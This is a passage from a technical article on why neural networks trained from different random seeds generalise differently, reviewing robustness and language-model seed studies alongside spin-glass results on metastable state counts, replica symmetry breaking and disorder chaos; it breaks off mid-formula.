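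Jordan does not know why variation appears with distribution shift, but links it to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In that analysis, predictions on inputs outside the range of the training data depend more on the initial weights. Barriers cannot explain this dependence, because the loss in logistic regression is convex.

### A test of the worst case

Networks trained from different seeds differ much more in whether tiny changes to an input can alter their answers. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, stopping each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then ran a program on each of 100 test images to try to prove that no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel could change the network's answer. A network's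 certified robustness is the share of images for which the program succeeds within five minutes.

At $\epsilon=0.007$ the average was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the highest and lowest networks were 83 points apart. The standard deviation of the same networks' accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also compare their result with the 0.1 points that Picard found earlier for ImageNet accuracy, but Picard used different networks and data.

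This spread is too large to be chance, since testing on only 100 images would contribute at most 5 points. When Le and Cao compared the networks' scores on the first 50 images with their scores on the last 50, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every $\epsilon$ they tried. The result was less clear for networks that detect frost in images of Mars. The standard deviations of their scores ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31, so chance may account for much of the variation.

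The figure of 28.9 also depends on where Le and Cao set the threshold. Average certified robustness falls from 81.6% at $\epsilon=0.006$ to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A spread of roughly this size could therefore come from networks that differ by about 0.001, a seventh of $\epsilon$, in the size of change they can withstand. The seed does affect how the function behaves close to the test images, but by less than the percentages suggest.

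### Does variation shrink with scale?

The two vision models in D'Amour and colleagues' study provide mixed evidence on whether larger networks differ less from run to run. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet ones, while two BiT runs differed on 6.4% and 25.3%. BiT makes fewer errors, which leaves less room for disagreement, but disagreement fell proportionally more than the error rate did. However, the spread in accuracy between runs was more than twice as large for BiT on altered-contrast images and ObjectNet. ResNet-50 labels only 9% of the altered-contrast images correctly, which leaves little room for its accuracy to vary. The models also differ in more than size, because all the BiT runs started from the same pretrained weights.

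*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained from scratch, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across runs of the same size. Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

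Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. $\kappa$ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and settled near 0.5. If two models each choose among four options equally often, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer about 63% of the time.

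Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the runs at each size to compare the full probabilities that the models assign to the next word or word fragment. If two models assign probabilities $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ to each possible continuation $s$, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)},$$

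which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence first fell, as all the models learned how common each word is. It then rose sharply as they began to use context, even though every model was still getting better at prediction. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the larger models slowly grew more alike again. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Common words and grammatical words such as "the" converged best. On rare words, models could end up further apart than they had been before training.

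For some abilities, though, runs with different seeds fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models from 200 seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, one group of runs mostly succeeded and the other mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

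They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models, after randomising parts of the last layers and training each model further from 80 seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new training data, some runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model learned the format, although these had also trained for five passes through the data instead of two. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, every run of the smaller model learned it too. The distribution of training loss across seeds, by contrast, had only one peak.

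Larger models can also differ more from seed to seed than smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, models with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Individual six-layer models were more consistent, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

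The timing of learning could produce such groups, though a supporter of the spin-glass explanation might take them for separate states. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the PolyPythias runs through training and recorded when each first completed a repeated sequence correctly. The ability appeared abruptly, at a time that varied with the seed. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

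Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to use. When they copied the attention patterns of a few heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. If runs differ because some have not yet made such a jump, the split may reflect when training stopped. This explanation is less plausible for the question-forming models, because each of the two groups had settled on a complete rule.

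All this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's largest. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. The only larger set they mention has ten models with 7 billion weights each, and its checkpoints were not public.

### The facts to explain

An explanation of why networks with different seeds generalise differently has to fit these facts:

- On familiar data, fully trained image classifiers differ by only a few hundredths of a point in true accuracy. They still disagree on individual inputs, and their errors are almost independent.
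- On shifted data the differences are real but uneven. They range from a fraction of a point on ObjectNet to tens of points on a few sentence constructions, and for some inputs every run fails alike.
- Held-out accuracy is usually a poor guide to performance under a shift, and success under one shift rarely predicts success under another.
- Some abilities divide runs into distinct groups even when their training losses do not.
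- Larger language models agree more closely in their next-word predictions and acquire some abilities more reliably. Rare words remain unstable, and on some tests larger models differ more from seed to seed than smaller ones.

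## Metastable states and replica symmetry breaking in spin glasses

Premise 1 of the spin-glass explanation requires exponentially many near-optimal states separated by barriers. Physicists and mathematicians have counted such states in several spin-glass models. They have also worked out how a glass at equilibrium divides its probability among its states. This is a separate question, although both answers are often called "many states".

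The complexity at energy $e$ per spin is

$$\Sigma(e)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\ln\mathcal N(e),$$

where $\mathcal N(e)$ is the number of metastable states with total energy close to $Ne$.

### The random energy model

The simplest case is the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980. It has $N$ spins and therefore $2^N$ configurations, but no explicit couplings. Each configuration receives its own energy, an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $N/2$. The chance that a given configuration has an energy near $Ne$ is about $e^{-Ne^2}$, so the expected number of such configurations is about

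$$2^N e^{-Ne^2}=e^{N(\ln 2-e^2)}.$$

The exponent reaches zero at $e=-\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx-0.833$, and the lowest energy lies near this value. At $e=-0.70$ the exponent is $0.203N$, which gives about $10^9$ configurations for $N=100$ and $10^{88}$ for $N=1000$ if we ignore factors that change more slowly than exponentially.

Nearly all of these configurations are metastable. For $N=100$ their energy is about −70. Reversing one spin gives a configuration with an unrelated energy, usually within about 7 of zero. Even the lowest of the 100 neighbours is usually at about −18, so any route out by single reversals must climb by about 50 at the first step. This climb approaches $0.7N$ in larger systems, so the barriers grow with system size.

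The model is an extreme case, because a small change to a network's weights normally changes its loss only slightly. But more realistic models, in which groups of $p$ spins interact, approach this one as $p$ becomes large.

### Counting in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

At zero temperature, a configuration of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is stable against flipping any single spin if every spin has the same sign as its local field, $h_i=\sum_j J_{ij}s_j$. In *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, Addario-Berry, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) computed how the expected number of these configurations grows with the number of spins.

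The expected number is $2^N$ times the probability that one given configuration is stable. If the local fields were independent, that probability would be $2^{-N}$, and there would be one stable configuration on average. But the coupling $J_{ij}$ contributes to the fields on both $i$ and $j$, which gives the products $s_ih_i$ and $s_jh_j$ a correlation of about $1/N$. Each product behaves like an independent standard Gaussian plus a small fluctuation $t$ that all the spins share. A shared fluctuation of size $t$ has probability of about $e^{-Nt^2/2}$, but it raises each spin's chance of being stable from $\tfrac12$ to $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian is below $t$. The chance that all the spins are stable is then about

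$$\exp\Bigl\{N\max_t\bigl[\ln\Phi(t)-t^2/2\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The maximum is −0.494, at $t\approx0.506$. Adding $\ln 2$ gives a complexity of 0.199, so on average there are about $e^{0.199N}$ stable configurations. Their typical energy is −0.506 per spin, well above the lowest energy of about −0.763, so most of them are not near-optimal.

At higher temperatures the spins keep fluctuating, so physicists describe a state by the average value $m_i$ of each spin. These averages satisfy the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) equations,

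$$m_i=\tanh\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\sum_j J_{ij}m_j-\beta(1-q)m_i\Bigr]\Bigr),\qquad q=\frac1N\sum_i m_i^2,$$

where $\beta=1/T$ is the inverse temperature. The subtracted term removes the influence that a spin exerts on itself through its neighbours. Alan Bray and Michael Moore made the classic count of the solutions in 1980. As Bray and Moore, in *The Complexity of Ising Spin Glasses*, restate it, the average number grows as $e^{N\Sigma(T)}$. At $T=0.2$ this is about $e^{0.05N}$. *Modified Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass* puts this at about 75 solutions for $N=100$, counting each solution and its reversal as one.

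However, a solution need not be a separate valley. The equations describe every stationary point of a free energy, a function that combines energy with the number of accessible configurations. *Computing the number of metastable states in infinite-range models* stresses the need to distinguish minima from saddles. Bray and Moore find that minima and saddles with one downhill direction have the same complexity, and that the states become marginally stable as $N$ grows. A marginally stable state has a direction in which the free energy is almost flat, so having many such states does not guarantee high barriers around each.

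Physicists have disagreed over whether this complexity is real. *Numerical study of metastable states in Ising spin glasses* explains that the 1980 calculation breaks a mathematical symmetry of the problem, and that the complexity would be zero if the symmetry held. Its numerical results indicate that the symmetry is broken. *Evidence for a Vanishing Complexity of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* uses numerical solutions to argue that the complexity is zero. Plefka (2019), in *The Marginal Stability of the Metastable TAP States*, accepts a finite complexity and finds nearly all the metastable states marginally stable. Boursier (2026), in *The Legendre structure of the TAP complexity for the Ising spin glass*, calls the picture "rich but not fully coherent". She attributes part of the problem to the original equations, which omit conditions that a state should satisfy. With a corrected free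 energy, she proves a lower bound on the average number of states, but her full formula remains a conjecture.

### Stationary points on a sphere

The weights of a network are real numbers, so a glass with continuous variables is a closer comparison. In the spherical $p$-spin model, the spins $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$ can take any real values with $\sum_i\sigma_i^2=N$, so a configuration is a point on a sphere. The energy is

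$$H(\sigma)=N^{(1-p)/2}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p}J_{i_1\dots i_p}\prod_{k=1}^{p}\sigma_{i_k},$$

where each index runs from 1 to $N$ and the couplings are independent standard Gaussian variables. For $p=3$, each term multiplies three spins.

A stationary point is one where the energy has no slope in any direction along the sphere. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. The Kac-Rice formula counts such points. For a function $f$ of one variable it reads

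$$\#\{x:f'(x)=0\}=\int\delta\bigl(f'(x)\bigr)\,|f''(x)|\,dx,$$

where $\delta$ is an extremely narrow spike of area 1 around zero. Where the slope $f'$ passes through zero quickly, it stays inside the spike over only a short range of $x$, and the spike alone would contribute $1/|f''|$. Multiplying by $|f''|$ makes every stationary point contribute exactly 1.

With $N$ variables, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, and the size of its determinant replaces $|f''|$. Averaging over the couplings, the expected number of stationary points with energy at most $Nu$ is

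$$\int \varphi_\sigma(0)\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\,|\det\nabla^2H(\sigma)|\;\mathbf 1\{H(\sigma)\le Nu\}\,\Big|\,\nabla H(\sigma)=0\Bigr]\,d\sigma .$$

Here $\varphi_\sigma(0)$ is the probability density for a zero slope at $\sigma$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the energy is low enough and 0 otherwise. The formula integrates the density of zero slope over the sphere, correcting for how sharply the slope vanishes at each point.

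Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses*, evaluated this integral. All points on the sphere are statistically alike, so one point is enough. At a stationary point of known energy, the Hessian is a random symmetric Gaussian matrix plus a multiple of the identity matrix, which shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount. A negative eigenvalue corresponds to a downhill direction. The lower the energy, the further the shift moves the eigenvalues upwards, and at the threshold energy per spin,

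$$-E_\infty=-2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}},$$

it is just enough to make nearly all of them positive. As *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) puts the result, typical stationary points are minima below the threshold, marginal at it and saddles above it. Auffinger and colleagues also prove that the probability of finding any minimum clearly above the threshold falls at least as fast as $e^{-cN^2}$ for some positive $c$.

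For $u\le-E_\infty$, the average number of minima with energy below $Nu$ has the exponent

$$\Sigma_0(u)=\tfrac12\ln(p-1)-\frac{p-2}{4(p-1)}u^2-\frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty}\!\sqrt{z^2-E_\infty^2}\;dz .$$

*Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* (Sagun, Güney and colleagues, 2014) puts the threshold for $p=3$ at −1.633 per spin and the lowest energy at −1.657, so all the minima lie within about 1.5% of the lowest energy. At the threshold the exponent is only 0.013, compared with 0.347 for stationary points of every kind. The next table compares this with the other counts, again omitting factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

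| Model | What the count includes | Exponent per spin | Average number for $N=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random energy model | Configurations near $e=-0.70$ | 0.203 | $10^{88}$ |
| Sherrington-Kirkpatrick, $T=0$ | Configurations stable to single reversals | 0.199 | $10^{86}$ |
| Sherrington-Kirkpatrick, $T=0.2$ | Solutions of the TAP equations | 0.05 | $10^{22}$ |
| Spherical, $p=3$ | All stationary points | 0.347 | $10^{150}$ |
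| Spherical, $p=3$ | Minima | 0.013 | 600,000 |
| Spherical, $p=2$ | All stationary points | 0 | 2,000 |

The last row shows that the form of the energy does not by itself determine the landscape's complexity. The spherical model with $p=2$ has random pairwise couplings, as the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model does, but its stationary points are the $N$ eigenvectors of the coupling matrix and their negatives, and only two of these $2N$ points are minima.

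For $p\ge3$, Auffinger and colleagues find that the stationary points form layers. The lowest layer, between $-E_0$ and $-E_1$ per spin, contains only minima. Saddles with one downhill direction first appear above it, saddles with two appear above a higher level, and so on up to the threshold. A path from the lowest minimum to another must cross a saddle, so it must climb by at least $N(E_0-E_1)$. For $p=3$, their formulas give a lower bound of about $0.004N$, which is small compared with the total energy but grows in proportion to $N$, as premise 1 requires.

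These results rely on Gaussian couplings. *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model* (2026) studies the same count for other distributions and notes that the stationary points may not be isolated when the couplings are discrete.

### Average and typical counts

The Kac-Rice formula gives an average over all possible couplings, and a few unusual samples can dominate it. Suppose that a fraction $e^{-0.1N}$ of samples have $e^{0.3N}$ minima each and the rest have $e^{0.05N}$. The average is then about $e^{0.2N}$, although almost every sample has only $e^{0.05N}$. The annealed complexity is the exponent of this average. The quenched complexity is the average of the logarithm of the number of minima, which describes a typical sample. *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape* (2024) notes that the annealed complexity is always an upper bound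 on the quenched one.

An average over random network layers can be very different from the typical case. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024) asked when the input to a layer with random weights can be recovered from its output. Each unit outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. An earlier calculation used the average Euler characteristic, a topological quantity, of a certain random set to predict that a layer needs about 8.34 outputs per input. Maillard and colleagues proved that about 7.65 are enough. Between these two values, the set is typically empty, but its average Euler characteristic is exponentially large.

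In the spherical model with $p\ge3$, the average number of stationary points between the lowest energy and the threshold is a reliable estimate of the actual number. Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, reviews his proof that the ratio of the two tends to 1. The proof compares the average of the squared count with the square of the average count. The squared count is the number of pairs of stationary points, and almost all of these pairs are nearly perpendicular, as two unrelated points on a high-dimensional sphere would be. Boursier explains that this argument fails for spins restricted to ±1. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has such spins, so its typical count is harder to establish than its average.

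### How equilibrium divides the probability

Counting states gives each one equal weight, but a system at equilibrium does not. At temperature $T$, a configuration $\mathbf s$ has probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E(\mathbf s)}$, so configurations with lower energy are more likely. A replica is an independent draw from this distribution.

If state $a$ has total probability $P_a$ and average spins $m_i^a$, the overlap of states $a$ and $b$ is $q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i^am_i^b$. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, write the distribution of the overlap between two replicas as

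$$P_J(q)=\sum_{a,b}P_aP_b\,\delta(q-q_{ab}).$$

Suppose there are two states, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Replicas in the same state have an overlap of 0.8, and replicas in different states have an overlap of 0.2. Two replicas share a state with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, so $P_J(q)$ has a spike of weight 0.58 at 0.8 and another of weight 0.42 at 0.2.

When there is more than one state, these weights differ between sets of couplings, however large the system. $P(q)$ is the average of $P_J(q)$ over the couplings. In a model where reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, $P(q)$ also has a mirror image at negative overlaps. The descriptions below omit it.

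### The replica trick

To find $P(q)$, physicists calculate the free energy, which requires the average of $\ln Z$ over the couplings, where $Z=\sum_{\mathbf s}e^{-\beta E(\mathbf s)}$. The logarithm makes the average hard to compute directly, so they use the identity

$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^n]-1}{n}.$$

For instance, if $Z$ is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the average of $\ln Z$ is $\ln4\approx1.39$. The right-hand side is 1.40 at $n=0.01$. The logarithm of the average of $Z$, $\ln5\approx1.61$, is a worse approximation.

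The next step is to compute $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ for whole numbers $n$. In that case $Z^n$ is a sum over $n$ replicas with the same couplings. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the average over the Gaussian couplings gives, up to factors that do not matter for large $N$,

$$\mathbb E[Z^n]\approx\sum_{\mathbf s^1,\dots,\mathbf s^n}\exp\Bigl(\frac{\beta^2N}{4}\sum_{a,b}Q_{ab}^2\Bigr),$$

where $Q_{ab}$ is the overlap of replicas $a$ and $b$. The couplings have disappeared, and the replicas now depend on each other through these overlaps. Large overlaps increase each term, but far more sets of configurations have small overlaps. For large $N$ a single matrix $Q$ gives the best compromise and dominates the sum.

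The next step, extending a result for $n=1,2,3,\dots$ down to $n=0$, is doubtful. Maillard and colleagues point out that many extensions can agree at those whole numbers. Each assumption about the form of $Q$ leads to a different extension and a different picture of the states.

### One spike, two spikes or a continuous range

Permuting the replicas leaves the formula unchanged, so David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick assumed in 1975 that all pairs have the same overlap $q$. This is replica symmetry. In their model $q$ then satisfies

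$$q=\mathbb E_z\bigl[\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\bigr],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. Above $T=1$ the only solution is $q=0$. Below it a positive solution appears, which would mean that the system freezes into one state. But at low temperatures this solution gives a negative entropy, as Sherrington and Kirkpatrick themselves pointed out. The entropy of a system of ±1 spins cannot be negative, so the assumption had to be wrong.

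Giorgio Parisi's solution of 1979 sorts the replicas into groups. With four replicas in groups of two, the matrix is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&q_1&q_0&q_0\\q_1&1&q_0&q_0\\q_0&q_0&1&q_1\\q_0&q_0&q_1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad q_1>q_0 .$$

With $n$ replicas in groups of size $m$, a fraction $(m-1)/(n-1)$ of all pairs lie within one group. As $n$ goes to zero this becomes $1-m$, and $m$ turns from a whole number into a number between 0 and 1. The result is

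$$P(q)=m\,\delta(q-q_0)+(1-m)\,\delta(q-q_1).$$

One-step replica symmetry breaking groups replicas by state. Two replicas in the same state have overlap $q_1$, and two in different states have overlap $q_0$. Splitting each group into smaller groups gives two-step breaking, and repeating the split indefinitely gives full replica symmetry breaking, in which overlaps fill a continuous range.

| Form of equilibrium | Shape of $P(q)$ | Example |
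|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry | One spike | Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model above $T=1$ |
| One-step breaking | Two spikes | Random energy model below $T\approx0.60$ |
| Full breaking | A continuous part, usually with a spike at the highest overlap | Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model below $T=1$ |

In the random energy model, one-step replica symmetry breaking can be derived without the replica method. The configurations at energy $e$ have a combined weight of about $e^{N(\ln2-e^2-\beta e)}$, which is largest at $e=-\beta/2$. As the temperature falls, the equilibrium energy decreases until it reaches −0.833 at $T_c\approx0.60$. There are no lower levels to occupy, so below $T_c$ a few of the lowest configurations hold most of the probability. Two replicas are then either in the same configuration, with overlap 1, or in unrelated ones, with overlap near 0. The average probability that they coincide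 is $1-T/T_c$, so at $T=0.30$ the overlap distribution has two spikes of equal weight.

The spherical model with $p\ge3$ behaves similarly at low temperature. For odd $p$, Subag proves that nearly all the probability lies in thin bands around a few of the lowest minima. Two replicas from the same band have one fixed positive overlap, and two from different bands have an overlap near zero.

### Three replicas

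Parisi's groups within groups impose a rule on any three replicas. In the limit of large $N$, their overlaps satisfy

$$q_{12}\ge\min(q_{13},q_{23}),$$

and the same holds for every relabelling. The two smallest overlaps must therefore be equal. Overlaps of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 are possible, with two replicas close to each other and equally far from the third, like two siblings and a cousin in a family tree. This property is called ultrametricity.

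Most sets of points are not ultrametric. If we reverse 15% of the spins in any configuration A to get B, then reverse a different 20% to get C, the overlaps are 0.7 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.3 between A and C. This breaks the rule that the two smallest overlaps must be equal, because B lies between A and C. Solutions spread evenly along a line, as in the two-feature model, would give many such triples, so ultrametricity is a much more specific prediction than a wide range of overlaps.

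### What mathematicians have proved

The free energy that Parisi obtained from the replica trick is correct, although the trick still has no general justification. As Subag recounts, Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that the free energy per spin has a limit as $N$ grows. In the same year Guerra proved that Parisi's formula is a bound on that limit. His proof gradually replaces the couplings with simpler random fields arranged in a hierarchy. Michel Talagrand proved the matching bound within a year for a class of models that includes Sherrington-Kirkpatrick. Dmitry Panchenko later extended the result to more general interactions for ±1 spins, and Wei-Kuo Chen did so for spherical spins.

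Panchenko also proved that overlaps satisfying the Ghirlanda-Guerra identities are ultrametric. Under these identities, when a new replica is added to $n$ existing ones, its overlap with replica 1 is an independent draw from $P(q)$ with probability $1/n$. Otherwise it equals one of replica 1's overlaps with the other existing replicas, chosen with equal probability. Subag states the result for "generic" models, which mix interactions among groups of spins, with infinitely many different group sizes. The plain Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has only pairwise interactions, so it is not generic, but adding a weak mixture of the missing interactions makes it generic.

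All these theorems concern models in which every spin can interact with every other. Physicists still debate whether real magnets, whose atoms interact mainly with nearby ones, behave the same way.

### Two separate claims

Complexity is a property of the landscape, whereas replica symmetry breaking describes how probability is distributed at one temperature, and a system can have either without the other.

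The random energy model at $T\approx0.71$ has a large complexity and no replica symmetry breaking. Its equilibrium energy is −0.70 per spin, so for $N=1000$ the probability is spread over about $10^{88}$ metastable configurations. The chance that two replicas are in the same one shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. Replicas in different configurations have an overlap close to zero, so $P(q)$ has one spike. The spherical model has a similar regime above its transition temperature. Subag reports that Gérard Ben Arous and Aukosh Jagannath proved that the probability there shatters into many separate pieces. A single spike in $P(q)$ is therefore compatible with one state or with exponentially many.

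The reverse case occurs in the random energy model at $T=0.30$ if we set every energy except the lowest thousand to zero. Those thousand configurations still hold nearly all the probability, so $P(q)$ keeps its two spikes. But the rest of the landscape is now flat, leaving only a thousand minima however large $N$ is, so the complexity is zero.

Advani and colleagues describe a less artificial example of probability divided among a few states, the Hopfield network, whose couplings store $P$ patterns of ±1s. If the patterns are few and the temperature is suitable, the network has $2P$ valleys regardless of its size, one around each pattern and one around its reversal. Two replicas have a large positive overlap if they are in the same valley and almost no overlap if they are near different patterns.

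Even in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the proof of Parisi's formula did not settle the dispute about the number of TAP states. Knowing how the probability divides at equilibrium is not enough to tell whether a count of stationary points is right. Kent-Dobias (2023), in *When is the average number of saddle points typical?*, constructs models in which some saddle points have correlations that make an average count unreliable, even though the equilibrium states never have them.

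Neither property determines where an algorithm stops. In the random energy model with $N=1000$, consider a search that starts from a random configuration and flips single spins as long as each flip lowers the energy. It stops when all 1,000 neighbouring configurations have higher energy, usually at around −0.08 per spin. It almost never gets near −0.833, the energy of low-temperature equilibrium, or −0.70, even though there are $10^{88}$ metastable configurations at −0.70. A search may also find some states more often than others. *Modified Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass* reports that repeated numerical searches for TAP solutions in one sample found the lower states more often, and attributes this to their larger basins of attraction.

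Sagun and colleagues ran gradient descent on the spherical model with $p=3$, using 5,000 random starts for each system size. In large systems, the runs ended in a narrow band just above the threshold of −1.633, not at the few minima near −1.657 that dominate low-temperature equilibrium. Premise 2, that separate training runs end in separate states, therefore needs evidence about training itself, even when the loss's complexity and $P(q)$ are known.

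## What happens when the couplings or the training data change

The counts and overlaps so far are for a spin glass with fixed couplings. A small change in the couplings can replace the lowest-energy states with almost unrelated ones, an effect called disorder chaos. Networks trained from different seeds can also differ widely, but this is not disorder chaos because the training set, which corresponds to the couplings, stays the same.

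To measure disorder chaos, physicists mix each coupling $J_{ij}$ with a little of a fresh one, $J'_{ij}$, drawn independently from the same distribution. Wang, Machta and Katzgraber (2016), in *Bond chaos in spin glasses revealed through thermal boundary conditions*, use

$$\tilde J_{ij}=\frac{J_{ij}+c\,J'_{ij}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

with $c$ between 0 and 0.1. The denominator keeps the variance of the couplings the same. Even at $c=0.1$, old and new couplings have a correlation of 0.995. Let $R$ be the overlap between the lowest-energy configuration for the old couplings and the one for the new couplings. The model shows disorder chaos if $R^2$ approaches zero as $N$ grows, for any fixed $c$ above zero. The square is there because reversing every spin changes the sign of $R$ but not the energy.

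At positive temperature, two replicas differ even when their couplings are identical. In *Temperature and Disorder Chaos in three-dimensional Ising Spin Glasses*, Katzgraber and Krząkała therefore take the mean squared overlap between a replica with the old couplings and one with the new, and divide it by the mean squared overlap between two replicas with the old couplings. A ratio of 1 means the change added nothing to the usual difference between replicas, and a ratio near 0 means chaos. Experiments on networks need the same kind of baseline, the difference that reseeding alone produces.

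### One weak link

A system of two groups shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. Each group contains $N/2$ spins, and strong positive couplings force all the spins within a group to agree. Weak couplings of both signs join the two groups and add up to +0.1. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the common values of the spins in each group, the energy is

$$E=E_0-0.1\,S_AS_B ,$$

where $E_0$ comes from the strong couplings. The energy is lowest when the groups agree. Now change one of the weak couplings by −0.2, so that their sum becomes −0.1.

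| Sum of weak couplings | Energy if the groups agree | Energy if they are opposite |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | $E_0-0.1$ | $E_0+0.1$ |
| −0.1 | $E_0+0.1$ | $E_0-0.1$ |

The lowest-energy configuration now has one whole group reversed, so its overlap with the old one falls from 1 to 0. The lowest energy is unchanged, and the old configuration is only 0.2 above it, however many spins the groups contain.

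*Ground State Stability and the Nature of the Spin Glass Phase* (2021) studies this kind of change, in which one coupling varies and the others stay fixed. The spins that reverse when a coupling passes its critical value form its critical droplet, which here is one entire group. In *Spin glass phase at zero temperature in the Edwards–Anderson model*, Chatterjee (2023) proves that the average critical droplet grows with the system in a more realistic model, which places spins on a lattice and couples only neighbours. In a box of side $L$, it contains at least a constant times $L$ spins.

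The old configuration no longer has the lowest energy, but it is still metastable, because reversing any single spin would violate strong couplings. McKenna and Wu (2026), in *A Simple Approach to the Complexity of Mean Field Ising Spin Glasses*, call this survival disorder persistence. They find that in models where groups of four or more spins interact, the average number of configurations that are local minima both before and after the change grows exponentially with $N$, for any change short of replacing the couplings entirely. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, shared local minima disappear once the change exceeds a finite threshold. These results are averages, and a given minimum may well not survive as large a change. The distinction between local minima and the lowest-energy state matters for learning because training only has to reach a point that it cannot easily improve, which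 need not be the lowest, so chaos in the lowest-energy state would not by itself move such a point.

### Why large systems are more sensitive

Daniel Fisher and David Huse in 1986, and Alan Bray and Michael Moore in 1987, gave a general argument for chaos in models with short-range couplings by comparing two energies. The first is the energy required to reverse a connected droplet of spins of width $\ell$ in the original system, which is about $\ell^{\theta}$. The exponent $\theta$ is small because the droplet's boundary crosses both satisfied and unsatisfied couplings, whose contributions largely cancel.

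Now change every coupling by a random amount of typical size $\delta$. Changes inside the droplet do not affect the cost, since reversing both spins of a pair leaves their product the same. Only the boundary matters. It crosses about $\ell^{d_s}$ couplings, where $d_s$ is the dimension of this rough surface, and a sum of that many random terms has a typical size of $\delta\,\ell^{d_s/2}$. If $d_s/2$ is larger than $\theta$, this sum outgrows the original cost at widths beyond about

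$$\ell_c\sim\delta^{-1/\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{d_s}{2}-\theta .$$

Many droplets wider than $\ell_c$ then lower the energy when reversed, so they are reversed in the new lowest-energy configuration. A large enough system contains such droplets, however small $\delta$ is.

In three dimensions, $\theta\approx0.2$ and $d_s\approx2.6$, which gives $\zeta\approx1.1$. Making the change ten times weaker therefore increases $\ell_c$ about eightfold. In simulations, Katzgraber and Krząkała measured $\zeta\approx1.16$, and Wang and colleagues measured $1.01\pm0.04$. Both used boxes of at most ten spins on a side, so any conclusion about much larger systems is an extrapolation. *Disorder chaos in spin glasses* adds that when $\ell_c$ exceeds the size of the system, most of the effect comes from rare cases in which a large droplet reverses.

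A change of temperature can cause a similar rearrangement while the couplings stay fixed. This temperature chaos is harder to observe because, as Katzgraber and Krząkała found, it sets in at lengths roughly nine times greater than chaos caused by changing the couplings. *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) describes it as the most natural explanation for rejuvenation, in which a spin glass that has settled at one temperature seems to start over when cooled further.

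### Chatterjee's theorem

The first proof of disorder chaos in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model came from Chatterjee (2009), in *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses*. The theorem assumes Gaussian couplings, a temperature above zero and no external field, meaning that nothing outside the system pushes the spins towards +1 or −1. Replace a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the couplings with independent copies, then draw one replica at equilibrium with the old couplings and one with the new. Their overlap $R$ satisfies

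$$\mathbb E(R^2)\le\frac{C(1+\beta)}{p\,\ln N},$$

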